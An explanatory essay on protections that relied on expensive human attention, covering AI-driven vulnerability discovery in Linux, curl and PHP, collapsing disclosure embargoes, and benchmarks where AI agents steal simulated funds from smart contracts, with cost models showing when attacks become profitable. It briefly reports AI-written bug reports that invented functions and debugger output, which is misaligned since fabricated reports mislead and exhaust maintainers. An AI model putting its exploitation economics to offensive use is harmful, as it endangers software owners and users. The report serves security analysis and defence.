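# Social safeguards that depend on human attention being expensive

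## What does it mean for a safeguard to depend on costly attention?

Some protections work only because looking closely takes too much time. For example, a family might post holiday photographs to a public profile while still abroad. The pictures show that the house is empty, and a patient stranger could work out the address from a street sign in an older picture and a surname in a school newsletter. A burglar could in principle do this for every family in the city, but burglars mostly don't bother, because each family would take hours and most profiles give away nothing useful. The family has taken no precautions, but it is safe from this kind of burglar because the search isn't worth the effort.

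An *attention-dependent safeguard* is a protection that holds only because careful scrutiny costs more than it usually returns. The *scrutiny cost* is the money or skilled time needed to examine one target well enough to act on the findings. A target can be a house, a piece of software, a court file, an anonymous account or a tax rule. Skilled attackers have never read most of the code in use, and hardly anyone looks up most public records, investigates most pseudonyms or looks for the gaps in most rules. AI systems can now do much of this reading, comparing and searching for a small fraction of what people charge, so protections that relied on the expense are weakening.

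The lock on the family's front door works differently. A burglar can spend all afternoon learning its make and looking up its mechanism, and he still has to pick it or force it. The law against burglary also applies just as fully to someone who has studied the house for a month. The purest case is a cryptographic key, the long secret number that unlocks an encrypted message. Designers of encryption assume that the attacker knows the whole method and lacks only the key. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, so a machine that tried a trillion every second would need roughly ten billion billion years to try them all. The message would still be secret if the machine were a thousand times cheaper.

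The boundary is a bit blurry, because some locks have flaws that a locksmith can find, and a law needs police with time to enforce it. A rough test is to ask whether the protection would still hold if a competent person examined the target closely, for free. It would for the encrypted message but not for the holiday photographs, and a cheap padlock is somewhere in between.

### When someone looks

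A simple model covers most of what follows. Someone looks at a target when

*p* × *v* > *c*

where *p* is the chance of finding something usable, *v* is what the find is worth to the searcher, and *c* is the scrutiny cost.

Suppose that one public profile in fifty reveals both an address and the dates when the house is empty, so *p* = 1/50, and that this information is worth $1,000 to a burglar. Examining a profile then has an expected return of $20. If examining one takes an evening of skilled work and *c* = $200, burglars won't bother, because going through fifty profiles would cost $10,000 and bring in about $1,000. If *c* falls to $2 and nothing else changes, the same fifty profiles cost $100 to examine and still bring in about $1,000, so a burglar may decide to look.

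More generally, a fall in *c* newly exposes every target whose expected return, *p* × *v*, lies between the new cost and the old one. The number exposed depends on how expected returns are distributed. Imagine a thousand targets (again with invented numbers), of which 10 have an expected return above $200, 90 fall between $20 and $200, 400 fall between $2 and $20, and 500 fall below $2. When scrutiny costs $200, searchers look at 10. At $20 they look at 100, and at $2 they look at 500. The original 10 were worth searching even at $200, and their owners have probably learned this and added defenses. The 490 newly exposed targets have no history of attack and no defenses, and until the cost fell their owners had no particular reason to want any.

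The model needs a few adjustments to fit real searchers. The value *v* depends on the searcher and need not be monetary. A vengeful former spouse may put an enormous value on one particular address, and high scrutiny costs never gave much protection against such a person, only against strangers with no special interest in the target. The probability *p* also changes as *c* falls. A machine that can compare the photographs with every school newsletter in the region will find addresses that a tired human misses, and if *p* rises from 1/50 to 1/20, the expected return on each profile rises from $20 to $50. Competition reduces the return, because an empty house that ten burglars have found is worth much less to the tenth.

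Skilled searchers also have limited time. An expert with two hundred working days a year spends them on the best targets and skips the rest, including many that would have been worth investigating. Venture in Security (2026), a newsletter about the security industry, says that attackers could investigate a few organizations deeply or many shallowly, and that the work involved limited how much of the internet they could examine properly. It argues that discussions of attackers focus too much on their sophistication, when the number of targets they can investigate matters almost as much. Software agents, which are AI models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as web search, lower the cost of each investigation and also raise the limit on how many a searcher can do, since one searcher can run a thousand agents at once.

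### Reading, writing and acting

Discussions of cheap AI often confuse the cost of reading with the cost of writing, though the two can change separately. The cost of reading, *c* in the model, is what it takes to examine a target and understand what is there. The cost of writing is what it takes to produce something, such as a letter of complaint, a job application or a program. When writing becomes easier, the usual problem is volume. An office can no longer assume that every long letter took somebody an evening, and this can happen without anyone having learned anything about a target.

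The cost of acting comes after the reading. Our burglar, now in possession of an address and a date, still has to drive to the house, break a window, sell what is inside and risk prison. Call this cost *a*. The searcher pays it only when the search succeeds, so the condition for looking becomes

*p* × (*v* − *a*) > *c*

With *a* = $700, the expected return in the invented example drops from $20 to $6, which still makes the search worthwhile at *c* = $2. With *a* = $1,500, the burglary loses money even when the information is free, so no reduction in the cost of reading would make it worthwhile.

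A demonstration that an AI system can find some kind of secret for two dollars measures *c*. Predicting harm also requires an estimate of *a*, which may not fall with *c*. When the target is a computer on a network, a machine can often act as well as read, so both costs drop at once. When acting means a visit, a lawsuit or an arrest, *a* stays roughly the same, and a good deal of protection can survive even after everything has become readable.

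### Why people seldom notice such a safeguard

The family is protected because people read slowly and want to be paid. Nobody designed or chose this protection, so nobody is responsible for it. No budget funds it, no law names it, and no official checks every year that it still works. A locksmith who discovers that a popular lock opens with a bent hairpin can call the manufacturer, but there is no equivalent person to call when reading gets cheap.

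Unlike a lock, which may be scratched after resisting a burglar, this kind of safeguard leaves no trace when it works, because the burglar never opened the profile. A long period without incidents is therefore only evidence that the target was safe at the old value of *c*, though it looks like evidence that the target is safe now. Anyone who estimates a risk by counting past incidents assumes that old value, usually without realizing it.

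Venture in Security argues that even the security industry quietly relied on obscurity for decades while insisting that it was no real strategy, since one of the simplest reasons most flaws and misconfigured systems escape attack is that nobody finds them. This kind of safeguard can fail without anything breaking, which makes the failure easy to miss. FAI's *AI and Leviathan* (2023), an essay from a US think tank, imagines everyone suddenly owning X-ray glasses while all the locks still work.

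Parts of the idea are old, though. The scarcity of attention was central to the economist Herbert Simon's 1971 essay on how to design organizations. Simon argued that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention." Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) gives the context of this line, the essay's best known. The same sentence adds that somebody has to allocate attention efficiently among too many sources, and Jonaityte and Warglien begin their account of the field with this point in *Attention and Organizations*.

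Simon was writing for the organization that has to do the reading, for which the shortage of attention is a problem to manage. The same shortage protects people whose files are waiting to be read. By the inequality above, an organization that allocates its attention efficiently opens the files with the highest expected return and leaves the others closed.

In *United States v. Jones*, a US Supreme Court case about a GPS tracker that police had attached to a suspect's car, Justice Alito (2012) wrote that before computers, the greatest protections of privacy were "practical" rather than constitutional or statutory. Watching someone for weeks was difficult and expensive, so the police rarely did it. Three other justices joined his opinion. Such protections disappear with little notice partly because their loss doesn't necessarily involve anyone breaking a law. Alito also warned that technology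 can change what people expect to keep private, and that the public may accept less privacy in exchange for convenience or security. US courts decide many privacy cases by asking what privacy a person could reasonably expect, so if technology lowers those expectations, the legal protection may shrink along with the practical one.

### How fast the cost is falling

The best-known estimate of how fast AI is getting cheaper comes from the research group Epoch AI. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks (standard tests of AI performance) in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. They found that this price falls by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In their leading example, OpenAI's model o3 could score 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level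 science in January 2025, at an average cost of 30 cents a question. Less than eighteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for 0.04 cents a question.

How fast the price of AI falls depends on the kind of work. Roodman and Bye estimate that it falls 7- to 10-fold a year for game puzzles and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. The rate also depends on how long models have been able to do the work. Just after a model first reaches a level of performance, the price of that level falls at a rate of 75-fold a year, and two years later the rate has slowed to 4.7-fold. The early period is the dangerous one for safeguards that depend on costly attention. As long as no model can do a particular kind of scrutiny, *c* is a human wage and the price of AI doesn't affect it. Once a model can, *c* drops from the wage to the price of using the model, which then falls at its fastest.

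Other ways of measuring AI prices give much slower declines. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, combined 21,024 posted prices with a capability scale built from benchmark scores. He estimated that the list price per token (the fragment of text by which AI companies charge) fell by about 40% a year at constant quality between January 2025 and July 2026, with an uncertainty range of 10% to 59%. The decline came in steps as new models went on sale, with half of it in February and September 2025. Prices of models already on the market barely moved. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) estimates that prices fell by 71% a year at constant quality, but finds that the average price buyers paid fell by only 17%, because buyers kept moving to newer and better models.

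These numbers differ partly because they measure different things. We can see how the choice of number matters by returning to the invented burglar. If we assume that the scrutiny cost *c* starts at $200 and falls at the same rate as one of the measured prices, the family becomes worth examining once *c* drops below $20.

| What the measure tracks | Fall per year | Time for *c* to go from $200 to $20 |
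|---|---|---|
| Cheapest way to reach a given benchmark score (Roodman and Bye) | 13-fold, or about 92% | about 11 months |
| List price at constant quality, weighted by use (*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*) | 71% | about 22 months |
| List price per token at constant quality (Zhu) | about 40% | about 4½ years |
| Average price that buyers paid (*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*) | 17% | about 12 years |

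The first row is probably the most relevant to a safeguard, because Epoch AI tracks the price of the cheapest model that is good enough, which is what a searcher looks for, rather than the market's average price. Still, the lowest listed prices among the more capable models in Zhu's data fell by only 37% to 57% a year, depending on the cutoff for "more capable." Some of the remaining gap may arise because Epoch AI measures the cost of answering a question, which includes savings from newer models that use fewer tokens. A price per token doesn't reflect those savings.

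None of the four rows measures scrutiny cost itself. Benchmark questions are short and have known answers, whereas examining a real target can involve long documents, dead ends, repeated attempts and many findings that may be wrong. Roodman and Bye themselves call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market. Zhu tried to measure the price of a completed task and could not establish that it had fallen. However, the data covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's list of the cheapest at each level, too few to test the 13-fold estimate.

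The human part of the work may also remain expensive. Suppose a machine examines each profile for $2, and a person then spends $30 worth of time checking each one it flags. If the machine flags 10 profiles in 50, checking adds an average of $6 per profile, and the total cost of $8 is below the $20 expected return. If it flags 40 in 50, checking adds $24, and the total of $26 exceeds the return. Only one flagged profile is useful in either case, so the two cases differ only in *precision*, the share of a system's guesses that are right. At a precision of 1 in 40, the burglar would have no financial reason to search even if the machine were free.

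## How did unread code protect software, and does it still?

Software is a good first case because programmers number flaws and date fixes, which lets us count what happened once reading code took less human effort. A *vulnerability* is a flaw that lets someone make a program do what its owner forbids, such as hand over a customer list or run a stranger's commands. An *exploit* is a working way to use one. Some vulnerabilities survive for decades in important code. The Hacker News' *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.5* (2026) lists several that researchers found with AI, including one that had sat for 23 years in the core of OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. OpenBSD publishes its source code, the human-readable form of a program, so anyone could read it, but few people had the skill to find the flaw, and most of them worked on something else.

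### Where the experts looked

In *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (March 2026), Thomas Ptacek, who worked for 15 years finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, describes how experts chose their targets. Researchers find vulnerabilities by following outside data through a program until it reaches code that mishandles it. That code is seldom in an obvious security component, such as password storage. At one stage the best exploit developers were studying how programs draw fonts, down to how particular font libraries arrange their data in memory, because font code handles a lot of data that an attacker can control and offered a way into browsers, their real target.

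In the model above, *v* for a browser was high enough to pay for months of tedious study. A printer or a router might take just as long to study, and a criminal who breaks into one can win a ransom from a hospital or a regional bank. Ptacek says this is good money but much less than a reliable attack on Chrome would bring, so the most skilled people didn't bother. Browser makers, under constant attack, hired experts and learned to update their products automatically. Much of the other equipment never got even a basic automated test, and fixing it can require someone to drive to an inconvenient location and press a button.

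Ptacek concludes that software was safe partly because of good engineering and partly because of "a scarcity of elite attention." He argues that IT departments across North America had planned on that scarcity.

He also thinks that AI agents are almost perfectly suited to this kind of search. Before it is given a particular program, a large model has already absorbed vast amounts of source code, including how the parts of well-known systems connect, and the published catalogue of *bug classes*, the recurring kinds of mistake that exploits build on. Finding a vulnerability then largely means matching those patterns against the code and working out whether an outsider's input can reach the faulty line. An agent doesn't get bored with this. It can also test its guesses, because an exploit either works or fails. This greatly changes the economics, since our burglar had to pay a person to check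 every profile that the machine flagged, whereas an agent can often check a suspected vulnerability by trying to use it.

Ptacek's main evidence came from Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, whose team had used the model Claude Opus 4.6 to find 500 validated, high-severity vulnerabilities. Carlini used hardly any of the elaborate analysis tools that Ptacek had expected a search on this scale to need, and by Ptacek's account the success rate was almost 100%. The search also worked on quite different kinds of software, including Ghost, a popular system for publishing websites, where it found a flaw that exposed the site's database.

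Ptacek predicted that within months a large share of serious vulnerability research would consist of pointing an agent at source code and asking it to find vulnerabilities. He expected that exploit developers would no longer have to choose their targets carefully and would "just aim at everything."

### Linux and curl

The first large numbers came from the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers and Android phones. According to TechSpot's *AI is finding thousands of bugs in Linux* (2026), the kernel averaged about 500 CVEs (publicly catalogued vulnerabilities) per release from version 6.9 to version 6.19. The figure rose to about 1,000 from version 7.0 and passed 1,500 in version 7.2, with AI tools finding most of the bugs in recent releases. In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the kernel's private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable."

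These counts overstate the danger. Most of the new CVEs are low-priority or affect obsolete drivers, and the code's maintainers dealt with some of them by deleting the affected code, including everything that supported ISDN, an old kind of digital telephone line. The counts are also high because the kernel developers now assign their own CVEs and give them to almost any bug that can affect a running system, according to a post by Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu Linux, quoted in Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026). But the developers started doing this in February 2024, before version 6.9 came out, so the earlier average of 500 already reflects the change. AI is the obvious explanation for the tripling since then.

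Canonical responded by moving to a two-week cycle for kernel updates. It also aims to offer a safe workaround, where one exists, within 24 to 48 hours of a vulnerability becoming public, so users have some protection before the *patch* (the change that removes the flaw) is ready.

Curl, a small tool for transferring data, has many billions of installations. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, calls its source code one of the most closely scrutinized in the world. To attract that scrutiny, the project ran a *bug bounty*, which paid outsiders who reported real vulnerabilities. Then people began submitting AI-written reports. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) shows one that describes a nonexistent function and a crash that doesn't happen, and includes invented debugger output. Rejecting such reports many times a day wore the volunteers out, and on 1 February 2026 the project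 ended the bounty and left HackerOne, the platform that had handled it.

The reports kept coming, but their quality improved. By September 2026 few were worthless, although many described ordinary bugs that posed no security risk, and people running the same tools sent in the same findings. The two waves match the distinction drawn earlier between writing and reading, because AI first made it easier to write something that looked like a vulnerability report and only later made it easier to read the code well enough to have something to report. Stenberg adds that the newer findings tend to be less serious, as one would expect in code that experts had already searched for years.

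Stenberg names more than two dozen other projects under the same pressure. The change is sharpest at a smaller one, the file-copying tool rclone. The programmer Willison (2026) quotes its maintainer, Nick Craig-Wood, who received about 20 security reports in the project's first ten years and then more than 40 in a single month. Craig-Wood says about 75% of them contain something that needs attention.

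| What people counted | Before | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CVEs per Linux kernel release (TechSpot) | about 500 | over 1,500 in version 7.2 |
| Security reports to kernel maintainers (TechSpot) | 2–3 a week | 5–10 a day |
| Security reports to rclone (Willison) | about 20 in ten years | over 40 in a month |
| Security flaws fixed in Chrome, spring 2026 (Stenberg) | 30 | 127 |
| Vulnerabilities fixed by Apple, spring 2026 (Stenberg) | 20 | at least 52 |

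Chrome is a surprising entry, since by Ptacek's account browsers got all the attention. Evidently the few hundred brilliant people studying them still missed plenty of flaws.

### The PHP emergency

PHP is a programming language that runs nearly 70% of websites, including WordPress sites and Wikipedia. On 19 August 2026, researchers at the security company Wiz found the first of several vulnerabilities in PHP itself, using their own tool and the models Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-5.6 Sol. By 21 August they had confirmed that a stranger without a password could run commands on servers using Drupal and WordPress, two popular publishing systems. They told PHP's security team on 24 August. The team acknowledged the reports on 21 September and released a patch on 21 October, according to the timeline that Willison (2026) reproduces.

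Somebody published a working PHP exploit just before the patch came out, as Kelly (2026) reports in *Fixes issued for critical PHP vulnerabilities*. That same week, on the evening of 20 October, PHP's maintainers told everyone to prepare to update. Several governments and companies such as Nintendo took websites offline to wait for the fix, according to Greig (2026) in *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities*. Accounts of the first day's damage differ. The security journalist Krebs (2026), in *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today*, wrote that attackers were already exploiting the flaws, while a security firm told Greig that it had seen many attempts, using tools built with AI, but no successes so far. Two weeks later, a headline read that the exploit "ravages servers."

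Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, reports that a small team of maintainers had known about the PHP bug for two years. Tzadik, Tamari and colleagues (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, Wiz's own account, say that at least one of the vulnerabilities affects every PHP version of the past decade. In a passage that Krebs quotes, they add that the underlying mistakes had been there for decades, but that proving them exploitable took a chain of steps "at the edge of what human researchers could practically achieve." AI models made that proof much easier.

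For PHP, the effort of scrutiny lay mostly in discovering that a known kind of mistake was dangerous. Maintainers probably put off fixing the bug because nobody knew how to turn it into an attack, though they were short of time and may have had other reasons. Any project with a long list of old, apparently harmless bugs now has a reason to go back through it.

### Hidden code, quiet fixes and forgotten versions

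Companies often sell software without its source code. Buyers get only machine instructions, so an attacker has to do the extra work of figuring out what these do, which is known as reverse engineering. Ptacek writes that "no defense looks flimsier now than closed source code." He says that reverse engineering was already mostly a minor obstacle, even for entry-level teams, and that agents can either translate the instructions back into something like source code or reason about them directly.

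Public evidence for this is thinner than for open code. A news digest by spbavarva (2026) reports that Wiz used AI reverse engineering in April to find a serious vulnerability in GitHub, the site where many programmers keep their code. Stenberg lists Microsoft's 167 fixes in the spring as a near-record for the company, and Krebs reported in October that it had patched more than 1,400 flaws. But Microsoft can read its own source code, so these totals are better evidence of how many vulnerabilities closed code can hide than of how easily an outsider could find them. Stenberg advises projects that are thinking of hiding their code that "going proprietary is no fix."

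Another protection is the *embargo*, a quiet period between the discovery of a vulnerability and its announcement. The finder tells the maintainers privately, and everyone keeps it secret while the maintainers prepare a patch. In open-source projects, the fix often appears in the public code before the announcement, without a label identifying it as a security fix. This works as long as nobody reads through the thousands of routine changes to find it.

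In May 2026 a security expert posted a link, without comment, to a change in the Linux kernel. According to Jericho (2026), in *Vulnerability embargos are dead*, a second researcher worked out what the change fixed, wrote an exploit and published it on 7 May, five days before the embargo was due to end. The second researcher had to know what an unexplained link from that expert usually meant. By August this kind of monitoring seemed to be automatic. Willison reports the experience of Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the programming language OCaml. Within about ten minutes of people sharing a security fix for discussion, his website was receiving probes for that type of flaw. He would normally have expected this to take a few days. He also found that his own AI agents could discover the exploit from a rough idea of the problem. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress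 Exploit Timeline*, quotes his conclusion that "just the rumour of a security issue" now seems to be enough.

Embargoes also assume that nobody else will find the same flaw in the meantime. Suppose that hostile strangers rediscover it at random, on average once every *D* days. An embargo of *T* days then survives with probability

*e*^(−*T*/*D*)

If *D* is 1,000 days, a 90-day embargo has a 91% chance of holding. If *D* is 30 days, the chance falls to 5%, and even a one-week embargo fails about a fifth of the time. These values of *D* are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, because hostile finders don't announce themselves. Honest finders do report flaws, and Bachmeyer (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a message to an open-source security mailing list, notes that several groups using AI had reported the same flaw while the first report was still under embargo. Bachmeyer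 therefore wants projects to refuse embargoes on any flaw that a language model found and to fix it in public as fast as they can.

On the same mailing list a month earlier, Stanley (2026) had argued that this goes too far. He wrote that AI services were slow and expensive, so saying that anyone could find the same flaw with the same model amounted to saying that anyone could find any flaw with enough time and money. That was fair in April, but the argument depends on the price of AI services, which is falling fast. Stanley was already telling his colleagues to avoid embargoes unless they had to use them.

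Even a publicly known fix can fail to reach users. Programmers usually repair a vulnerability in the *main branch*, the copy of the code where they do new work. They then have to copy the repair into the released versions that people run, which is called *backporting*. Roi Nisimi, a researcher at Orca Security, searched for repairs that had never been backported and described the results in a podcast interview, *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026). Only a project's maintainers know which old versions they still support, so much of the work is manual, and small teams would rather build features. Some had set up a label to trigger the copying automatically but never used it.

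The result is a public description of a security flaw that the software still has. In many of Nisimi's cases, the fix cites the official security notice, so the maintainers knew what they were fixing. Finding these gaps used to require comparing the histories of huge numbers of projects line by line. An automated search now posts its results to Nisimi's chat channel, "Vulnerabilities While We Sleep", and he puts the total in the thousands.

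### Checking and fixing

In May 2026, six weeks into Project Glasswing, a program that gave selected defenders early use of Anthropic's model Mythos, the company and its partners had found 23,019 vulnerabilities in more than 1,000 open-source projects. According to Risky Bulletin's *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs* (2026), the finders rated 6,202 of them as high or critical, or suspected that they were. People had confirmed more than 1,500 of these, and almost 100 had patches. Six weeks is a short time for repairs, which explains some of the gap, but people were clearly finding flaws much faster than they were fixing them.

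The delay starts with checking. Stenberg cites a Contrast Security example in which an AI scan of a business application with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. If an engineer spent 30 minutes on each finding, the review would cost about $128,000, or $36 per finding, compared with 9 cents per finding for the scan. The burglar has the same problem with flagged profiles, but a maintainer can't stop when checking is no longer worthwhile, because any finding might be another case like PHP.

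GitHub and its owner Microsoft tried checking AI bug findings before maintainers saw them. In a pilot that Wolf and Cochran (2026) describe in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, they cut thousands of raw findings to 99 checked, private reports for six open-source projects. A small team can work through the average of about 16 reports per project. *Patch the Planet* (OpenAI, 2026) introduces a program in which security engineers likewise review findings from OpenAI's models before maintainers see them.

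The best test so far of whether AI models can fix vulnerabilities is 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026). The researchers had two leading models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, write 6,480 patches for six severe vulnerabilities in open-source programs, including Linux and Chrome. They discarded 400 attempts in which a model appeared to have looked up the official fix. Of the remaining 6,080, 26.0% removed the vulnerability cleanly. Another 20.1% removed it but changed something else about the program's behavior, for instance by rejecting valid input as well as malicious input. The other 53.9% left the vulnerability in place, added a new one, or both.

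The share of clean fixes rose to 31% when the model got only correct information about the flaw and fell to 15% when the information was wrong. More than a third of the patches that worked were fragile, because they blocked one route to the dangerous code but left the code in place.

The researchers deliberately chose hard cases. Keith Hoodlet, who co-wrote the study, explains in Bressers (2026), *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*, that the flaws had to be less than two months old so that the models couldn't have memorized the answers. Each full repair also touched several parts of the code. Routine flaws are probably easier to patch. Critics told 1Password that the study's limits on cost and tools may have held the models back, and Anthropic advised checking patches by running them instead of just reading them. Still, an attempt cost only $2 to $3. With one clean patch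 in four, that makes about $10 per clean patch, and working out which of the four is clean costs more than generating them.

The people who do that work are often unpaid. In the Electronic Frontier Foundation article *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source*, Quintin (2026) notes that PHP depends on a few volunteers working in their free time. Craig-Wood says that GitHub used to assign a CVE number in two or three days and now takes three to four weeks, so he releases fixes with the number still pending.

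A patch protects only those who install it. A researcher at the firm Detectify told Greig that roughly half of all PHP websites run versions too old to receive the October patch, and that probably nobody is watching those sites. He said attackers were already listing servers by PHP version, ready to compare the old code with the new as soon as the fix came out. Greig reports that with AI, most attackers can turn a patch into a working exploit in under an hour.

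### How the objections have held up

Ptacek shared his forecast with veteran researchers before publishing it. None disagreed about the direction, but a friend at a large software vendor thought layered defenses would keep exploits difficult even after vulnerabilities became easy to find. A browser, for example, runs web pages in a sealed compartment called a *sandbox*, so an attacker who breaks the page-handling code still has to break out of it.

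Jericho, in *Vulnerability Research Isn't Cooked; It's Burned Beyond Recognition*, replied that the friend was roughly right about the most sophisticated attacks and wrong about most others. Sandboxes don't protect a website that passes a stranger's text straight to its database. Later events fit Jericho's view. In July 2026 a researcher at the firm Searchlight Cyber used GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, a model available to paying customers, to build an exploit for WordPress. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Build WordPress Exploit Using OpenAI's GPT* reports that it worked without a password against a standard installation with no add-ons. The friend may still be right about browsers. The Hacker News lists five exploitable flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine among those found by AI, but a flaw in one component doesn't by itself get an attacker through every layer of protection.

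Another of Ptacek's contacts, whom he calls the smartest vulnerability researcher he knows, expected agents to produce working exploits for everything, but only as variations on published methods. Many of the best techniques are unpublished, so a model may not have learned them. The PHP and WordPress exploits were long and intricate, but neither proves that a model can invent a technique. That limit is less reassuring, though, because whatever techniques the models had were enough to endanger most of the web. Jericho had similarly observed in the spring that most intruders still get in by old and familiar methods.

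Jericho's own doubt was about speed. A couple of years earlier, he had asked ChatGPT to find simple flaws in a body of code, and it made up every flaw it reported and some of the files. Curl's volunteers would have found this familiar, but within months the messages they received showed that his experience was out of date.

The Reformed Analyst, a security newsletter, made the more practical complaint that discovery had never been the real problem. Security teams already had more findings than they could use, and they were reluctant to let any tool apply a fix until a person had checked it. This has held up very well as a description of defenders, and the 1Password results suggest that their caution is sensible. It doesn't describe attackers, who have no backlog to clear and need only one finding that works, so discovery was the real problem for anyone who might have attacked PHP in 2024.

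Ptacek's prediction that attackers would aim at everything is harder to judge because nearly all the evidence so far comes from famous software. Schneier points out in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that models perform best on code that resembles their training data, such as browsers and the Linux kernel, and are probably weakest on industrial controls, medical devices and old embedded systems. The latter group includes the printers and hospital machines that Ptacek worried about most. A shortage of attention may still be protecting these devices, and if that protection ends, someone will have to update them in person.

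## What happens when contracts nobody read get read?

The value of a flaw in ordinary software is hard to estimate because it depends on who runs the program and what an attacker can get out of them. On a blockchain, the shared public record behind a cryptocurrency, anyone can often look up the value. A *smart contract* is a program on a blockchain that holds money and moves it automatically, and its code is usually public. Few people who put money into one read its code, just as few people who buy software read the license. When contracts take little effort to read, the owners of smart contracts are in danger, because they can lose everything in them to the first stranger who finds a mistake. People who sign ordinary contracts should benefit, since the other side wrote the terms they don't read.

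### Programs that hold money

Anyone can check how much a smart contract holds. A searcher can also copy the blockchain's state to a private computer, try a theft there and count the takings before risking anything. In the model above, *v* is therefore known in advance. The cost of acting, *a*, is small because the theft is just another transaction and the thief can stay pseudonymous. Attackers' profits from 539 real thefts since 2020 had a median of $49,000 and a mean of $2.1 million (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *CyberChainBench*), so a few very large thefts account for most of the money.

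Contract owners publish their code so that users and auditors can inspect it. Huang, Ji and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Verified Source Becomes Attack Input* that this used to be fairly safe because defenders often put more expert effort into an audit than an attacker could justify spending on any single contract. That reasoning applies to projects that can afford auditors. People deployed about 9.4 million contracts on one blockchain, Binance Smart Chain, between April and October 2025, and most of these were never going to get an audit. If a contract holds $5,000, it makes no sense for either the owner or a thief to pay an expert to study it for a week.

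Developers usually can't patch a smart contract, because its code is permanent once deployed. Some use a *proxy*, a fixed contract that passes requests to a second one, which they can replace. Only 153 of the 541 thefts in *CyberChainBench* involved a proxy. In the other 72%, the owner couldn't replace the faulty code and could at most have moved the money out before the theft. Owners are also often pseudonymous, so someone who finds a flaw and wants to report it may have nobody to warn.

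### What a scan costs

In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues, working with Anthropic, published SCONE-bench, a set of 405 smart contracts that thieves had robbed between 2020 and 2025. An AI agent gets a contract's code, a simulated copy of the blockchain and an hour to steal from it. Between them, ten models robbed 207 of the contracts, taking $550.1 million in simulated money. Some models' training data may have included accounts of the thefts, so the researchers looked separately at contracts robbed after that data ended. The three strongest models succeeded on 19 of these contracts, or 56%, and took up to $4.6 million. Two of the 19 accounted for 92% of that sum.

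Somebody had already found a flaw in each of these contracts, so the benchmark is a poor guide to whether searching for flaws is profitable. To test that, the researchers ran agents on 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known flaws. Each was a token with published code, recent trades and at least $1,000 available on exchanges. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both found two new flaws, together worth $3,694. Running GPT-5 on all the contracts cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract, leaving a profit of $218 before labor costs.

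The break-even sum follows from the inequality *p* × *v* > *c*. Two flaws in 2,849 contracts is one in about 1,425, so a search pays only if the average flaw is worth more than

*c* / *p* = $1.22 × 1,425 ≈ $1,738

The two flaws were worth $1,847 on average, just above that threshold. The table compares GPT-5 with a person who spends half a day on each contract, at an assumed $500, and with an agent that costs a tenth as much as GPT-5. All three rows assume the search finds the same two flaws.

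| Who reads the 2,849 contracts | Cost of the scan | Break-even value per flaw | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person, at an assumed $500 per contract | $1,424,500 | $712,250 | −$1,420,806 |
| GPT-5, at $1.22 per contract | $3,476 | $1,738 | $218 |
| An agent at $0.122 per contract | $348 | $174 | $3,346 |

A tenfold fall in cost multiplies the profit by about 15 and makes smaller contracts worth searching. Another 20,651 tokens failed only the last of the researchers' filters, because they had less than $1,000 available. A thief who needs $1,738 to break even would have no reason to scan any of them, but at $174 some are worth scanning, if flaws are as common in them as in the larger contracts.

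Two finds is a very small sample. If the scan were repeated on similar contracts, the average number of finds could plausibly range from 0.24 to 7.2 (a 95% interval), which puts the break-even between roughly $480 and $14,000. But the researchers used simple filters, and a thief who could better guess which contracts have flaws would waste less money on the rest.

The tenfold fall may already have happened. At Roodman and Bye's rate, it would have taken from the October 2025 scan until about September 2026. Xiao and colleagues found a similar trend in the median number of tokens a Claude model needed for a successful theft. That number fell by 70% over four model generations, so the same budget bought about 3.4 times as many thefts as six months earlier. At that pace, the increase over a year would be 11-fold. However, this counts only successful thefts, and most of the money in the scan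 was spent on contracts where the agent found nothing.

The two flaws also show how little an owner may be able to do. The researchers wrote to the developers of one contract and got no answer, but an anonymous volunteer eventually rescued the money and returned it to its owners. They found no way to contact the developer of the other contract. Four days after the agent discovered that contract's flaw, a real thief independently used it to take about $1,000.

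### Later tests

OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026), published two months later, describes a benchmark made with the crypto investment firm Paradigm. The benchmark uses 117 serious contract flaws from 40 audits to test whether agents can find flaws, fix them and use them to steal. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0% on stealing, against 33.3% for GPT-5, which was about six months older. Agents did worse at finding flaws, partly because they sometimes stopped after the first one, a serious failing in an audit that wouldn't matter much to a thief.

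The benchmark has problems. The security company OpenZeppelin (2026) found at least four flaws labeled high severity that nobody could exploit in practice. Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, pointed out that most of the audits were old enough for the models to have seen them in training. They collected 22 real thefts that happened after the release of every model they tested. The best agent detected 65% of the flaws, but no agent completed a theft in 110 attempts.

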